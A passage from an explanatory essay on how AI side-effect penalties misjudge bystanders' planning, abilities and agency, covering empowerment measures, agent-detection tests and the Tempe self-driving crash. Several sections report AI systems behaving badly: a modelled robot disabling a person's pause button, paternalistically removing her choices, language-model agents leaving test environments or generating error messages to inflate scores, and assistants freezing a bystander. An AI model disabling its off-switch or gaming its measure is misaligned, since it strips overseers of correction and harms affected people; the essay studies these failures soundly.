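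The opposite mistake is to assume that people plan worse than they do. If the robot thinks the caretaker doesn't know the detour, it estimates his loss as 8 instead of 0.5, so it puts the crate in front of the cupboard. This ordinary over-protection raises the true total by only 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.

But assuming incompetence isn't always the cautious choice. The penalty measures a drop from the baseline, so it is small if the robot expects the person to do badly even in the baseline. Suppose the tool store has a code lock, and the robot wrongly assumes that Ana can't remember the code. It thinks she gets 0 whether or not the corridor is clear, so it estimates her loss as 0 and blocks the corridor. To be cautious, the robot would have to assume that she does well while the corridor is clear and badly once it is blocked.

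A low estimate of someone's competence can also lead the robot to treat removing her choices as a benefit to her. If the robot assumes a β of 1 in the menu example, it calculates that a person with 20 choices has −1.67 bits of power and a person with 2 has 0.10. It therefore counts removing 18 choices as a gain, which a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage. If the person actually chooses perfectly, her power falls from 4.32 bits to 1. This is a form of paternalism, because the robot restricts her choices for her own good based on a low estimate of her judgment.

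Heitzig and Potham expect similar behaviour where people could hurt themselves. They predict, without a formal analysis, that their robot would give someone the means of self-harm only if it believed she most probably wouldn't use them that way. Whether this is sensible protection or interference depends on how accurate the robot's belief is.

The robot also asks people to confirm commands, in case they were mistakes. Suppose a person makes a mistake in 10% of her choices and discounts each step of delay by a factor of 0.99. The robot does best to ask once, which raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. If it wrongly assumes a mistake rate of 30%, it asks twice, which lowers that chance by less than 0.01. Underestimating her competence has little effect here beyond an extra question.

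Misjudging how people would use a pause button can do more damage. In another of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person has more power while the robot is running than while it is paused, and the robot can disable the pause button. In one numerical example, she has 100 bits of power from her other activities with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button working only if it estimates that the chance of her pressing it at each step is below about 1 in 11. In most cases it also disables a separate button that would destroy the robot. If the robot overestimates how often she would pause it, it may disable the pause button, which she would need to stop the robot and correct the mistake.

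## Wrong assumptions about what bystanders can do

People's abilities are a separate part of the bystander model from their planning, since even a perfect planner can't lift a crate that is too heavy for her. The usual shortcut is to assume that people have the same abilities as the robot.

### The robot's abilities in place of the person's

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both take this shortcut by measuring what the agent itself can still do. Suppose the crate robot has wheels, a strong arm and a radio link to some of the doors. It and Ana can each do some things that the other can't.

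| Difference in ability | What the robot might block | Loss the robot estimates | Ana's actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the robot can lift the crate | The corridor, with the crate | 0.5, for the time it takes to lift the crate aside | 8 |
| Only the robot can open a certain door, by radio | That door, with the crate | 10 | 0 |
| Only Ana can climb stairs | The stairs, with the crate | 0 | 10 |
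| Only Ana can step over a hose | The way to the washroom, with a hose | 10 | 0 |

The robot can miss a loss or over-protect people both when it has abilities they lack and when it lacks abilities they have. A designer therefore can't make the robot cautious simply by assuming that people are weaker or stronger than it is.

Yang and colleagues point out a related gap in measures based on reachability, which count whether a state can still come about, whoever brings it about. Suppose the robot replaces Ana's door handle with a motor that only the robot controls, then opens the door whenever she approaches. She still gets through every time, so a reachability measure may show no loss, even though the robot now controls whether the door opens. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the influence of the bystander's own actions.

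### Empowerment and effective empowerment

The measure they use comes from work by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005, who treated the world as a communication channel. Imagine that Ana sends a message by choosing a sequence of *n* actions. An observer who sees only the state of the world *n* steps later has to work out what she chose. Her empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that she could get through:

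E(s) = max I(aⁿ ; sₜ₊ₙ | s)

Here aⁿ is the sequence of actions, sₜ₊ₙ is the later state and s is the present one. I is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the actions would reduce the observer's uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over all the probabilities Ana could assign to her possible sequences. If her actions always have predictable results, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can bring about. Two possible states give her 1 bit and four give her 2 bits.

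*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses effective empowerment, the mutual information between the actions a person tends to take and a state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead that state tends to be. Unlike standard empowerment, effective empowerment is not maximized over the ways the person could act.

The two versions can give different results for the same person. If Ana always leaves a hall by the north exit, an observer can predict her action, so her effective empowerment is 0. Blocking the exit can't reduce it, so a penalty based on effective empowerment wouldn't protect the only route she uses. A penalty based on the maximum would count the north exit, but it would give equal weight to the other exits, which she never uses.

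Neither version needs a list of goals, but both need other information about the person and her surroundings:

- The action set, meaning everything the person can do. In an illustration by Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors, and one is too small for the person. Opening it adds nothing to her empowerment, but the robot has to know her size to work that out.
- The transition model, which describes where actions lead. Another of the four doors opens onto the same place as a third, so opening both gives the person no more outcomes than opening one.
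- The noise, or how often an action has a result that the person didn't intend.
- The horizon *n*, which is how far ahead the calculation looks.
- The state description, which settles which outcomes count as different.

Effective empowerment also depends on how the person usually behaves.

### Four exits and a loose switch

Suppose Ben, who needs a ramp to enter the building, is in a room with four locked exits, each leading to a different place. The room also has a two-way heating switch that slips to the wrong position 10% of the time. An assistant can either unlock the exits or tighten the switch. Each exit has a step that Ben can't get over, but the assistant's model leaves out the steps.

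If Ben can use the exits, they are worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits, ignoring the option of staying where he is. If he can't, they are worth 0. For a two-way switch that slips with probability ε, the capacity is

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

which is 0.53 bits when ε is 0.1 and 1 bit when the switch never slips. The exits and the switch don't affect each other, so their capacities add up.

| What the assistant does | Ben's empowerment according to the model | Ben's actual empowerment |
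|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Unlocks the exits | 2.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Tightens the switch | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The assistant unlocks the exits, which does nothing for Ben, and leaves the switch loose. As with other errors in the bystander model, a smaller mistake might have done no harm. If Ben could use two of the four exits, unlocking them would be right, because they would be worth at least 1 bit to him and a tighter switch only 0.47 bits. If the assistant were unsure whether Ben could use the exits, it would unlock them whenever it thought the probability that he could was above about 0.23.

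A robot that only has to avoid doing harm can make the same mistake. Suppose the exits are open and the switch is tight, and the robot must put the crate either across the exits, blocking them, or against the switch, loosening it. Under the faulty model, blocking the exits would take 2 bits from Ben and loosening the switch would take 0.47, so the robot loosens his switch to protect exits he can't use. If Ana is in the room instead, and the robot assumes that nobody can get over the steps because its own wheels can't, it blocks the exits. She then loses 2 bits instead of 0.47.

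The standard calculation can also be wrong about how people respond when something goes wrong. Du and colleagues note that it fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, with no feedback. If Ben plans two presses in advance, only the last one affects the switch, so the switch is still worth 0.53 bits. But if he can see that the switch has slipped and press it again, it ends up wrong only 1% of the time and is worth 0.92 bits. Tightening it would then add only 0.08 bits.

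### A helper that blocked the corridor

Looking further ahead takes much more computation. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) calculates empowerment exactly with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for finding a channel's capacity. Each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of available actions, so five actions over 12 steps give about 244 million sequences.

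In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) showed that it can matter a lot how far ahead choice is measured. They trained a helper to increase the choices of another simulated agent, the leader, without knowing its goal. They measured choice in two main ways: by the number of states the leader can reach within *n* steps, and by how evenly probability is spread over the states it may reach later. In a deterministic environment, the second measure equals the leader's effective empowerment. The helper could estimate this measure by watching how the environment changed. Calculating maximum empowerment would have required the leader's action set and a simulator.

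The helper was tested in two small gridworlds. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In the other, the door was always open and the apple lay at the closed end of a corridor, so the helper only had to stay out of the way.

With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the helper blocked the corridor entrance, keeping the leader from the apple. The corridor scored low because a dead end offers few immediate choices and the helper looked only a short way ahead. The high discount factor gave weight to the leader's later choices, which led the helper to keep the leader out of low-scoring places. In the other gridworld, with a short horizon and a low discount factor, the helper didn't open the door. It behaved well in both gridworlds when the horizon and discount factor were both large.

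The researchers also ran the method of Du and colleagues on the same two gridworlds, at every horizon from 1 to 12.

| Horizon, in steps | Opened the door | Left the corridor clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 to 5 | Yes | No |
| 6 to 12 | No | No |

Only a horizon of 2 worked in both. The original code uses a horizon of 10, which failed in both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect the results varied so much because the method's estimate mixes the person's empowerment with the assistant's.

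To fix their own helper, they propose using a large enough horizon and discount factor. They also suggest formulating the problem with an explicit constraint, but don't test this. A horizon of 12 was effectively infinite on boards this small, but in two larger games, an apple-gathering task and a game of tag, the calculation took too much computation. They used a horizon of one step in those games, the setting most likely to cause trouble in the corridor, and reported no ill effects. The helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward in the apple-gathering task, and better in tag. But in both games the researchers calculated the leader's choices directly from its policy, so the helper had a correct model of how the leader behaved. They acknowledge that maximising choice doesn't yet guarantee that the other agent gets more of what it wants.

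A long horizon also has a drawback for the crate robot. Suppose the tool store is five steps away by the corridor and nine by the detour, and the robot counts the places Ana can reach within *n* steps. If *n* is less than 5, the store is out of range whether or not the corridor is blocked. If *n* is between 5 and 8, blocking the corridor removes the store from her options. If *n* is 9 or more, the store still counts in full when the corridor is blocked, even though Ana must walk four more steps to reach it. Looking further ahead to avoid the dead-end mistake would therefore make the robot ignore such delays.

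### Measuring spread instead of control

Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with a rough proxy in their Lunar Lander study because real people can't wait while a computer works through millions of action sequences. At each state, the program simulates ten random action sequences and calculates the variance of the lander's final positions. The copilot receives a bonus when those positions are widely spread.

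They also tested the proxy in their gridworld with the heavy blocks, where a goal-inferring assistant had sometimes put a block on the simulated person's goal. The proxy raised the average number of steps from 5.24 to 8.79 when the person started in a corner, and from 4.8 to 6.71 when the person started in the centre. Success fell from 100% to 99% in the corner and stayed at 100% in the centre. The researchers attribute the failures to inaccurate estimates, which occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

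They state that the proxy assumes noise that is about the same everywhere and small compared with the effect of the person's actions. Ben's switch does not meet this assumption. Random presses leave it on half the time whether or not it slips, so the variance is the same before and after the assistant tightens it. The assistant would get no bonus for a repair that nearly doubles Ben's control over the heating. Variance also depends on distance. Two exits 40 metres apart have a variance of 400, while four exits in a row, 10 metres apart, have a variance of 125, although they give a person twice as many bits.

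The bonus helped people land more often in Lunar Lander, but the benefit depended on how heavily the bonus was weighted. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. If the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept many future positions available but prevented the landing. Some players noticed that the more stable lander gave them less control over the left and right thrusters. Players' average rating for having sufficient control was still higher with the bonus (4.7 out of 7, against 3.6 without it), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

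### Learning a person's influence from experience

Myers and colleagues estimate effective empowerment without simulating random futures. Their assistant learns from experience to predict how likely a later state is given the present state, its own action and the person's action, and how likely that state is when the person's action is unknown. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second measures how much the person's action mattered, and the assistant receives it as a reward. On average, this reward equals the mutual information in the definition, apart from a constant that does not affect the best policy.

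In harder versions of the block gridworld, this method and the one by Du and colleagues eventually did about equally well with two blocks. With more blocks, up to ten, the older method did worse than an assistant acting at random, while the new one did much better. The table shows the average reward in three Overcooked kitchens, with a simulated cook trained to imitate people.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
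|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The method removes the need for a hand-written action set and transition model, but the assistant has to observe the person's actions, which Myers and colleagues say could be hard in practice. It also has to learn by trial and error around the person, so a crate robot would have to get in Ana's way before it learned that this reduces her influence.

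The method also assumes that the assistant and the person share the same state space. Suppose Ana can read the labels on the tool cabinets but the robot's sensors can't. Her choice between two cabinets doesn't change what the robot observes, so the robot would count it as no influence. Myers and colleagues, who did not test the method with real people, warn about a worse case, in which an agent that can restrict its own observations could raise its score by doing so without helping anyone.

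### Empowerment in language models

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding assistants built on large language models. The assistant is meant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To create training examples, they took finished programs, cut each one at a random point, and kept the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a high enough probability. They used these probabilities in place of the person's policy.

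This replaces a question about a programmer's abilities and habits with one about what a language model predicts. If the model predicts that a list will be in ascending order and the programmer wants descending order, the assistant will treat her decision as routine and make it for her. The training programs also came from a language model, as did the simulated programmer in the first test. In that test, the method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a standard training method.

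Eighteen people then tried the assistant, and 78% preferred it to an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. In the simulation, a continuation counted as "likely enough" if the model gave it a probability of at least about 80%, but the researchers used a threshold of about 6% for the study with people because participants in a pilot preferred it. All the tasks were competition-style programming problems.

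*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures the agents' own influence from records of what they did. Text makes states harder to identify because the same state can be worded differently, as in "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". In a gridworld described in varied wording, counting each sentence as a separate state gave an average error of about 0.30 bits. The paper's method, which learns to represent similar descriptions in similar ways, reduced the error to about 0.05 bits.

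Their estimates closely tracked the agents' success in three of four web-browsing domains, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. In one of those three domains, however, a model left the test environment for real websites in 40% of its attempts, which raised its measured empowerment but didn't help it complete the tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands that returned various error messages. Because each command affected which message appeared, these models scored higher than a more capable one. A robot that used the same measure to protect people's empowerment could preserve useless abilities, such as producing error messages.

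Other researchers study people's control over their lives without measuring it in bits. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the Claude assistant for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, lead them to value judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects. In one pattern, the assistant wrote a whole personal message and the user appeared to send it word for word. The user's measured empowerment needn't fall here, since the user still decides whether to send the message.

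*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests of whether an assistant guides a student towards an answer without giving it away. A measure with a short horizon could favour giving the answer, because the student can then finish the assignment at once. But what she can do next month depends on what she learns now, which a model with a fixed action set leaves out.

### Whether empowerment avoids a wrong model

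Du and colleagues argue that an assistant can help people without any prior assumptions about their goals, and so avoid the harm done by wrong guesses. Myers and colleagues say their approach needs only one structural assumption, that the environment includes actions taken by a person. On this view, errors from misreading a person's goals disappear. A robot that protects empowerment can't rule out the tool store as Ana's goal after misreading one of her steps, because it never had a list of possible goals.

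An assistant that protects options without modeling a person's goals can still make errors, but they come from its other inputs. The assistant that unlocked Ben's exits assumed nothing about his goals and was still wrong about him. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper blocked the way to the apple because of the horizon it used, and the language models scored points for error messages because of how the measure counted outcomes.

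Leaving out goals also causes a mistake even when every input is correct. Suppose Ana can end up in any of ten rooms within the horizon, including the tool store and the old paint cupboard, and the crate can cut off either of them. Losing either room takes her from log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The corridor's total is then 0.15λ, the cupboard spot's is 1 + 0.15λ, and the yard's is 4. No value of λ makes the robot choose the cupboard spot, which is the best place. It blocks Ana's corridor if λ is below about 26 and carries the crate to the yard if λ is higher.

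Proofs that empowerment benefits people also rely on assumptions about goals. Myers and colleagues prove that, with a γ close enough to 1, a person's average reward is at least a certain multiple of the square root of her effective empowerment. The proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, that she can eventually reach any state, and that her possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states. The last assumption makes the paint cupboard as likely a goal as the tool store. Myers and colleagues also give an example where more options would be the wrong aim. A family with a new child has fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to prevent the family from having children. Song and colleagues similarly point out that one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

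Moving the errors from assumptions about goals to assumptions about abilities may still be worthwhile, because some abilities are easier to check than goals. A robot can measure a doorway or watch someone climb a flight of stairs. Learning what people can't do is harder, since someone who never uses an exit may be unable to use it or may have no reason to. Checking also takes more work as the number of people grows. Yang and colleagues warn that adding each bystander's empowerment to the objective may require an unrealistic amount of knowledge about what each of them can do.

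However, the robot cannot learn the horizon or the state description by watching what Ana can do, because how far ahead to look and whether two rooms should count as different outcomes are judgments about what matters to her. If the robot weighted the ten rooms by how likely people are to want them, it could choose the cupboard spot again, but it would then need the estimates of people's goals that empowerment was supposed to replace.

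## Failing to notice bystanders, or taking them for something else

Most of the errors described so far concern a person the robot has already noticed. Before the penalty can account for anyone's goals or abilities, the robot's sensors have to detect something and its software has to classify it as a person. This can go wrong in four ways.

If the sensors miss Ana altogether, the penalty has no term for her, and the robot blocks the corridor, which makes the true loss 7 higher than using the cupboard spot would. A partial detection can have the same result. Suppose the software puts the probability that a shape in the corridor is a person at 40%, and the designer has set the robot to ignore anything below 50%. The expected loss from blocking the corridor is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, well above the cupboard spot's total of 1, but the robot counts it as 0. The right cutoff for this crate is 12.5%, where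 the expected loss equals 1. Other crates would need different cutoffs because the cutoff depends on how much the person could lose.

The sensors may detect Ana while the software classifies her as an object. If the robot takes her for a parked trolley, the penalty again leaves her out, and the robot also treats her as it treats trolleys, for example by pushing her aside. The robot may also mistake her movements for noise, meaning an unexplained disturbance in its surroundings, in which case it can gain by stopping them.

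The robot may also recognise an agent but mistake what kind of agent it is. Suppose Ana is carrying a bucket and the robot takes her for a painter. The corridor's total is then 0, the cupboard spot's is 11 and the yard's is 4, so the robot blocks the corridor. The penalty still has a term for Ana, but that term protects a cupboard she doesn't want.

Finally, the robot may mistake an object for an agent. If it takes a coat stand for someone waiting to use the cupboard, it carries the crate to the yard at an excess cost of 3, as it did for the imaginary painter.

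### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with an experimental self-driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

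| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
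| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted paths from the typical goal of each class of object and from the object's earlier positions. It normally gave a vehicle in a lane the goal of driving along it. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Every time the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was steadily crossing the road.

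Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough. The system did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from her speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

The same loss of evidence would undermine goal recognition in the crate example. Suppose the robot keeps switching between classifying Ana as a person and as a trolley, and each time starts again from equal probabilities for her goals. With β = 0.5, one step towards the store raises the probability that the store is her goal to 73%. Further steps would normally raise it more, but if the robot resets after every step, it never gets past 73%.

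By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car could no longer steer around the woman. The system then delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Here the hazard was real, and the delay made it worse. The car hit her at 39 mph.

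The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the operator, who was looking at her phone instead of the road, rather than to the classification errors. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. But it also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported that they occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions.

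After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk and would keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

The crash is evidence about bystander models but not about option-preservation penalties, because the car had a collision-avoidance system instead. A penalty that relied on the same predictions would, much of the time, have protected a vehicle's ability to continue along the next lane instead of the woman's ability to cross the road.

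### Seagulls and a vacuum cleaner

Treating an agent as an object can also make a machine too cautious. Saisubramanian and colleagues, citing a 2018 news story, describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls in the street. The cars had instructions to avoid obstacles, but their model didn't include the fact that gulls move when a car edges forward. The developers later added this. The mistake delayed the passengers but didn't harm the gulls.

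The same article mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that took a sleeping woman's hair for dust and sucked it in. This kind of accident became known only after people in Asia started using the machines, because some people there slept on the floor. Both cases come from press reports, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

The outcomes differ because the cars avoid obstacles and the vacuum cleaner sucks up dust. How dangerous a misclassification is depends on what the machine does to things in the class it wrongly assigns.

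### Comparing explanations of behaviour

One possible safeguard is to test whether something behaves like an agent, whatever it looks like. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test that uses only behaviour. A system is a device if it is best described by a rule for reacting to its inputs, and an agent if it is best described by a goal that it pursues. A falling stone is easier to describe with Newton's laws than as something that wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

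The test calculates

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability that an agent would behave in the observed way, averaged over a list of possible goals, and M_device is the same probability for a device, averaged over a class of possible rules. The formula assumes that agents and devices are equally likely before any behaviour is observed. The test therefore needs a list of goals, a map for working out the best route to each goal, an assumption about how often agents make mistakes, and a class of rules for devices.

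Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a gridworld with four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any of the balloons. A device chose each move based on what was in front of it and the direction of its last move, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The researchers chose the triangle's movements themselves.

| Movement | Probability that the triangle is an agent |
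|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | Almost 1 |
| To a balloon that is hard to reach, in 66 steps instead of the minimum 36 | Almost 1 |
| In circles for 25 steps | Almost 0 |
| Forward, turning at each wall | Almost 0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another, if the model lets goals change | Almost 1 |
| The same movement, if the model assumes a fixed goal | Almost 0 |
| At random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

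These results suggest that the test might mistake a night watchman who walks the same circuit, or a blind visitor who follows the wall, for a device. It could also miss anyone whose goal isn't on the list, because their route would look inefficient for every listed goal. The results for the changing goal show that even someone with a listed goal can fail the test if she changes her mind and the model doesn't allow for it.

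The starting probabilities matter most when the behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose somebody wanders around the building at random, as the triangle did in the last row, and would lose as much as Ana if the robot blocked the corridor. The robot gives an 8% probability that this is an agent, so the expected loss is about 0.6. That is below 1, so the robot blocks the corridor. If the robot had started out at least 63% sure that things moving around the building are agents, the probability would have stayed above 12.5% after the same evidence, and the robot would have kept the corridor clear.

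Orseau and colleagues present agency as relative to the observer, who brings a particular list of goals and class of rules. They describe a general version of the test in which the class of devices contains every possible computer program, with shorter programs treated as more likely, but this version cannot be computed exactly. They also suggest checking how well the results match human judgments, which they had not done.

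### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this test in *Discovering Agents*. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, describing it by a goal can't be much shorter than listing what it does. The test is also based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, so the test could wrongly count it as an agent.

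Their own criterion is that an agent would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would not adapt if somebody widened the pipe.

They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way otherwise. If it chooses the right-hand square, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Choosing the right-hand square now succeeds with probability 0.3, so the mouse switches to the left, which shows that it is an agent.

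If the experimenter then makes the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice. The mouse therefore cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into a procedure and prove that, under five assumptions, it correctly identifies every decision, goal and agent. The assumptions include that the experimenter can change how each variable depends on the others and that agents respond to every change in the best possible way. The researchers reason through example diagrams, so they report no error rates for real people or machines.

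The procedure can fail or give surprising answers in several situations:

- A finished thermostat doesn't adapt if somebody swaps the heater for a cooler, so it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently. Similarly, a trained AI whose policy no longer changes generally doesn't count, but the training process does.
- If a person and a robot share the same goal, the procedure merges them into one agent.
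- If somebody's choices affect only other people's outcomes directly, the procedure can classify those choices as chance events.
- The answer depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out a goal, the procedure may label a step towards that goal as the goal itself.

Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because people usually adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed. The crate robot would find this method harder to use. To see how Ana reacts, it might have to block the corridor, which is the harm the penalty should prevent. If she doesn't know about the detour, she may stand in front of the crate and wait, and the robot could wrongly conclude that she isn't an agent. Telling her about a change would be safer, but the robot would first have to suspect that she is a person.

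The two tests can also give different results. Orseau and colleagues say that the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead is naturally described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much simpler than its list of weights. Kenton and colleagues would generally not count such a network as an agent once its training had ended. Both tests would probably exclude someone asleep on the floor, who pursues no goal and adapts to nothing until she wakes up. A designer who wants to protect people therefore can't rely on either test alone to decide whom the penalty covers.

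### Assistants that froze the bystander

In the gridworlds of Yang and colleagues, the simulation tracked everyone's position, so detecting the bystander was not a problem, but the assistant's objective gave the bystander no value of its own. The user and the bystander each took the shortest route to a goal square, earned a reward of 1 on arrival, and then got a new goal elsewhere on the board. The assistant learned by trial and error in episodes of 50 steps, with one of two objectives. "Goal inference" rewarded it for helping the user reach the user's goal, and "empowerment maximisation" rewarded it for increasing the user's effective empowerment.

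Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant:

D = J(reference) − J(trained)

J is the bystander's expected effective empowerment, summed over the episode with later steps discounted. Effective empowerment at each step measures how much the bystander's actions determine its situation three steps later. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is greater than 0. The baseline is an assistant that acts at random, moving boxes around aimlessly, rather than one that does nothing.

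The table shows the share of the 400 random layouts, 100 for each level of ability, in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

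The two objectives gave significantly different results only in the last two rows. The definition counts any loss, however small, and the researchers estimated empowerment by simulating random futures, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could score around 50% by chance. Rates of 43% to 61% are therefore weak evidence of harm, while 96% is strong evidence. The rates of 27% and 31% suggest that the bystander was usually no worse off than with the random assistant.

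Yang and colleagues hypothesise that the result in the last row arose because goal inference treated the bystander's movements as noise worth removing, while empowerment maximisation had already allowed for random movement. When the bystander tried to move near the user, the assistant repeatedly froze it, which fits the hypothesis. But they report no experiment that isolates the cause, such as one that changes only the program's assumption about how the bystander moves.

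If the hypothesis is right, a wrong model protected the bystander. The assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because it falsely assumed that the bystander was moving at random rather than heading for a goal. This protection was accidental, and assistants still harmed bystanders in other ways in the layouts with the most disempowerment. Under empowerment maximisation, but not under goal inference, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stayed in it, though not in every training run. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and an assistant that could have moved any box left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

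A theorem in the paper connects these cases. Call an action a trade-off if, compared with what the reference assistant would do, it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be the discounted sum, over the episode, of how much more often the trained assistant chooses trade-offs than the reference does. If everything else the trained assistant does raises the bystander's empowerment by at most ε, it disempowers the bystander whenever ηδ > ε. For example, four extra trade-offs that each remove 0.5 bits outweigh gains of 1.5 bits elsewhere. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it explains why the same layouts gave such different results. The harm depends on both whether the layout allows trade-offs and how often the assistant chooses them.

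The percentages apply only to these small boards. The program that generated the layouts placed boxes around the user and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, so helping the user usually meant moving boxes that were not yet in the bystander's way. The assistant in the "goal inference" condition also saw the user's goal directly instead of inferring it. A real assistant would sometimes infer the wrong goal, and this experiment didn't measure how that would affect bystanders.

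The joint objective, which adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's, does give the bystander a value of its own. The researchers tested it on 110 other layouts, in which a player had to pick up a key before entering the goal. Across the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective significantly raised the bystander's reward and lowered the user's.

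Because these layouts differ from the earlier ones, the results don't show whether the joint objective would have stopped the freezing. Yang and colleagues also say there is no ground truth about whose interests should come first.

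## Miscounting bystanders and adding up their options

A robot can recognise everyone it meets as a person and still miscount them. Its tracking software may create a duplicate record for Ana when she leaves the corridor by one door and returns through another, or merge the records of two caretakers who walk close together in the same overalls. The robot's model may also include a phantom because the staff calendar lists somebody who is at home with flu, or lack the cleaners who arrive at six because the headcount was taken in the morning. The effect of such an error depends on how the robot combines the bystanders' values into one number.

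The penalty used so far adds up losses, so merging people into one record can hide a loss that is small for each person but large in total. Suppose ten caretakers use the corridor and each would lose 0.5 by taking the detour. Blocking the corridor causes a true total loss of 5, compared with 1 for the cupboard spot. If the robot has merged all ten caretakers into one record, it calculates a loss of 0.5 and blocks the corridor, causing an excess loss of 4.

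### Adding people up or looking at the worst-off

Alamdari and colleagues describe two ways of treating bystanders as separate individuals. The agent's final reward includes either a weighted sum or a minimum:

Σᵢ αᵢ · Vᵢ(s′)  or  minᵢ αᵢ · Vᵢ(s′)

Here Vᵢ(s′) is the return that bystander *i* can expect from the state the agent leaves behind, averaged over her possible value functions. Her caring coefficient is αᵢ. The joint objective of Yang and colleagues is a sum with equal weights. The minimum follows the "Rawlsian" idea of judging a society by its worst-off member. It is taken over different people, unlike a worst case over several models of one person.

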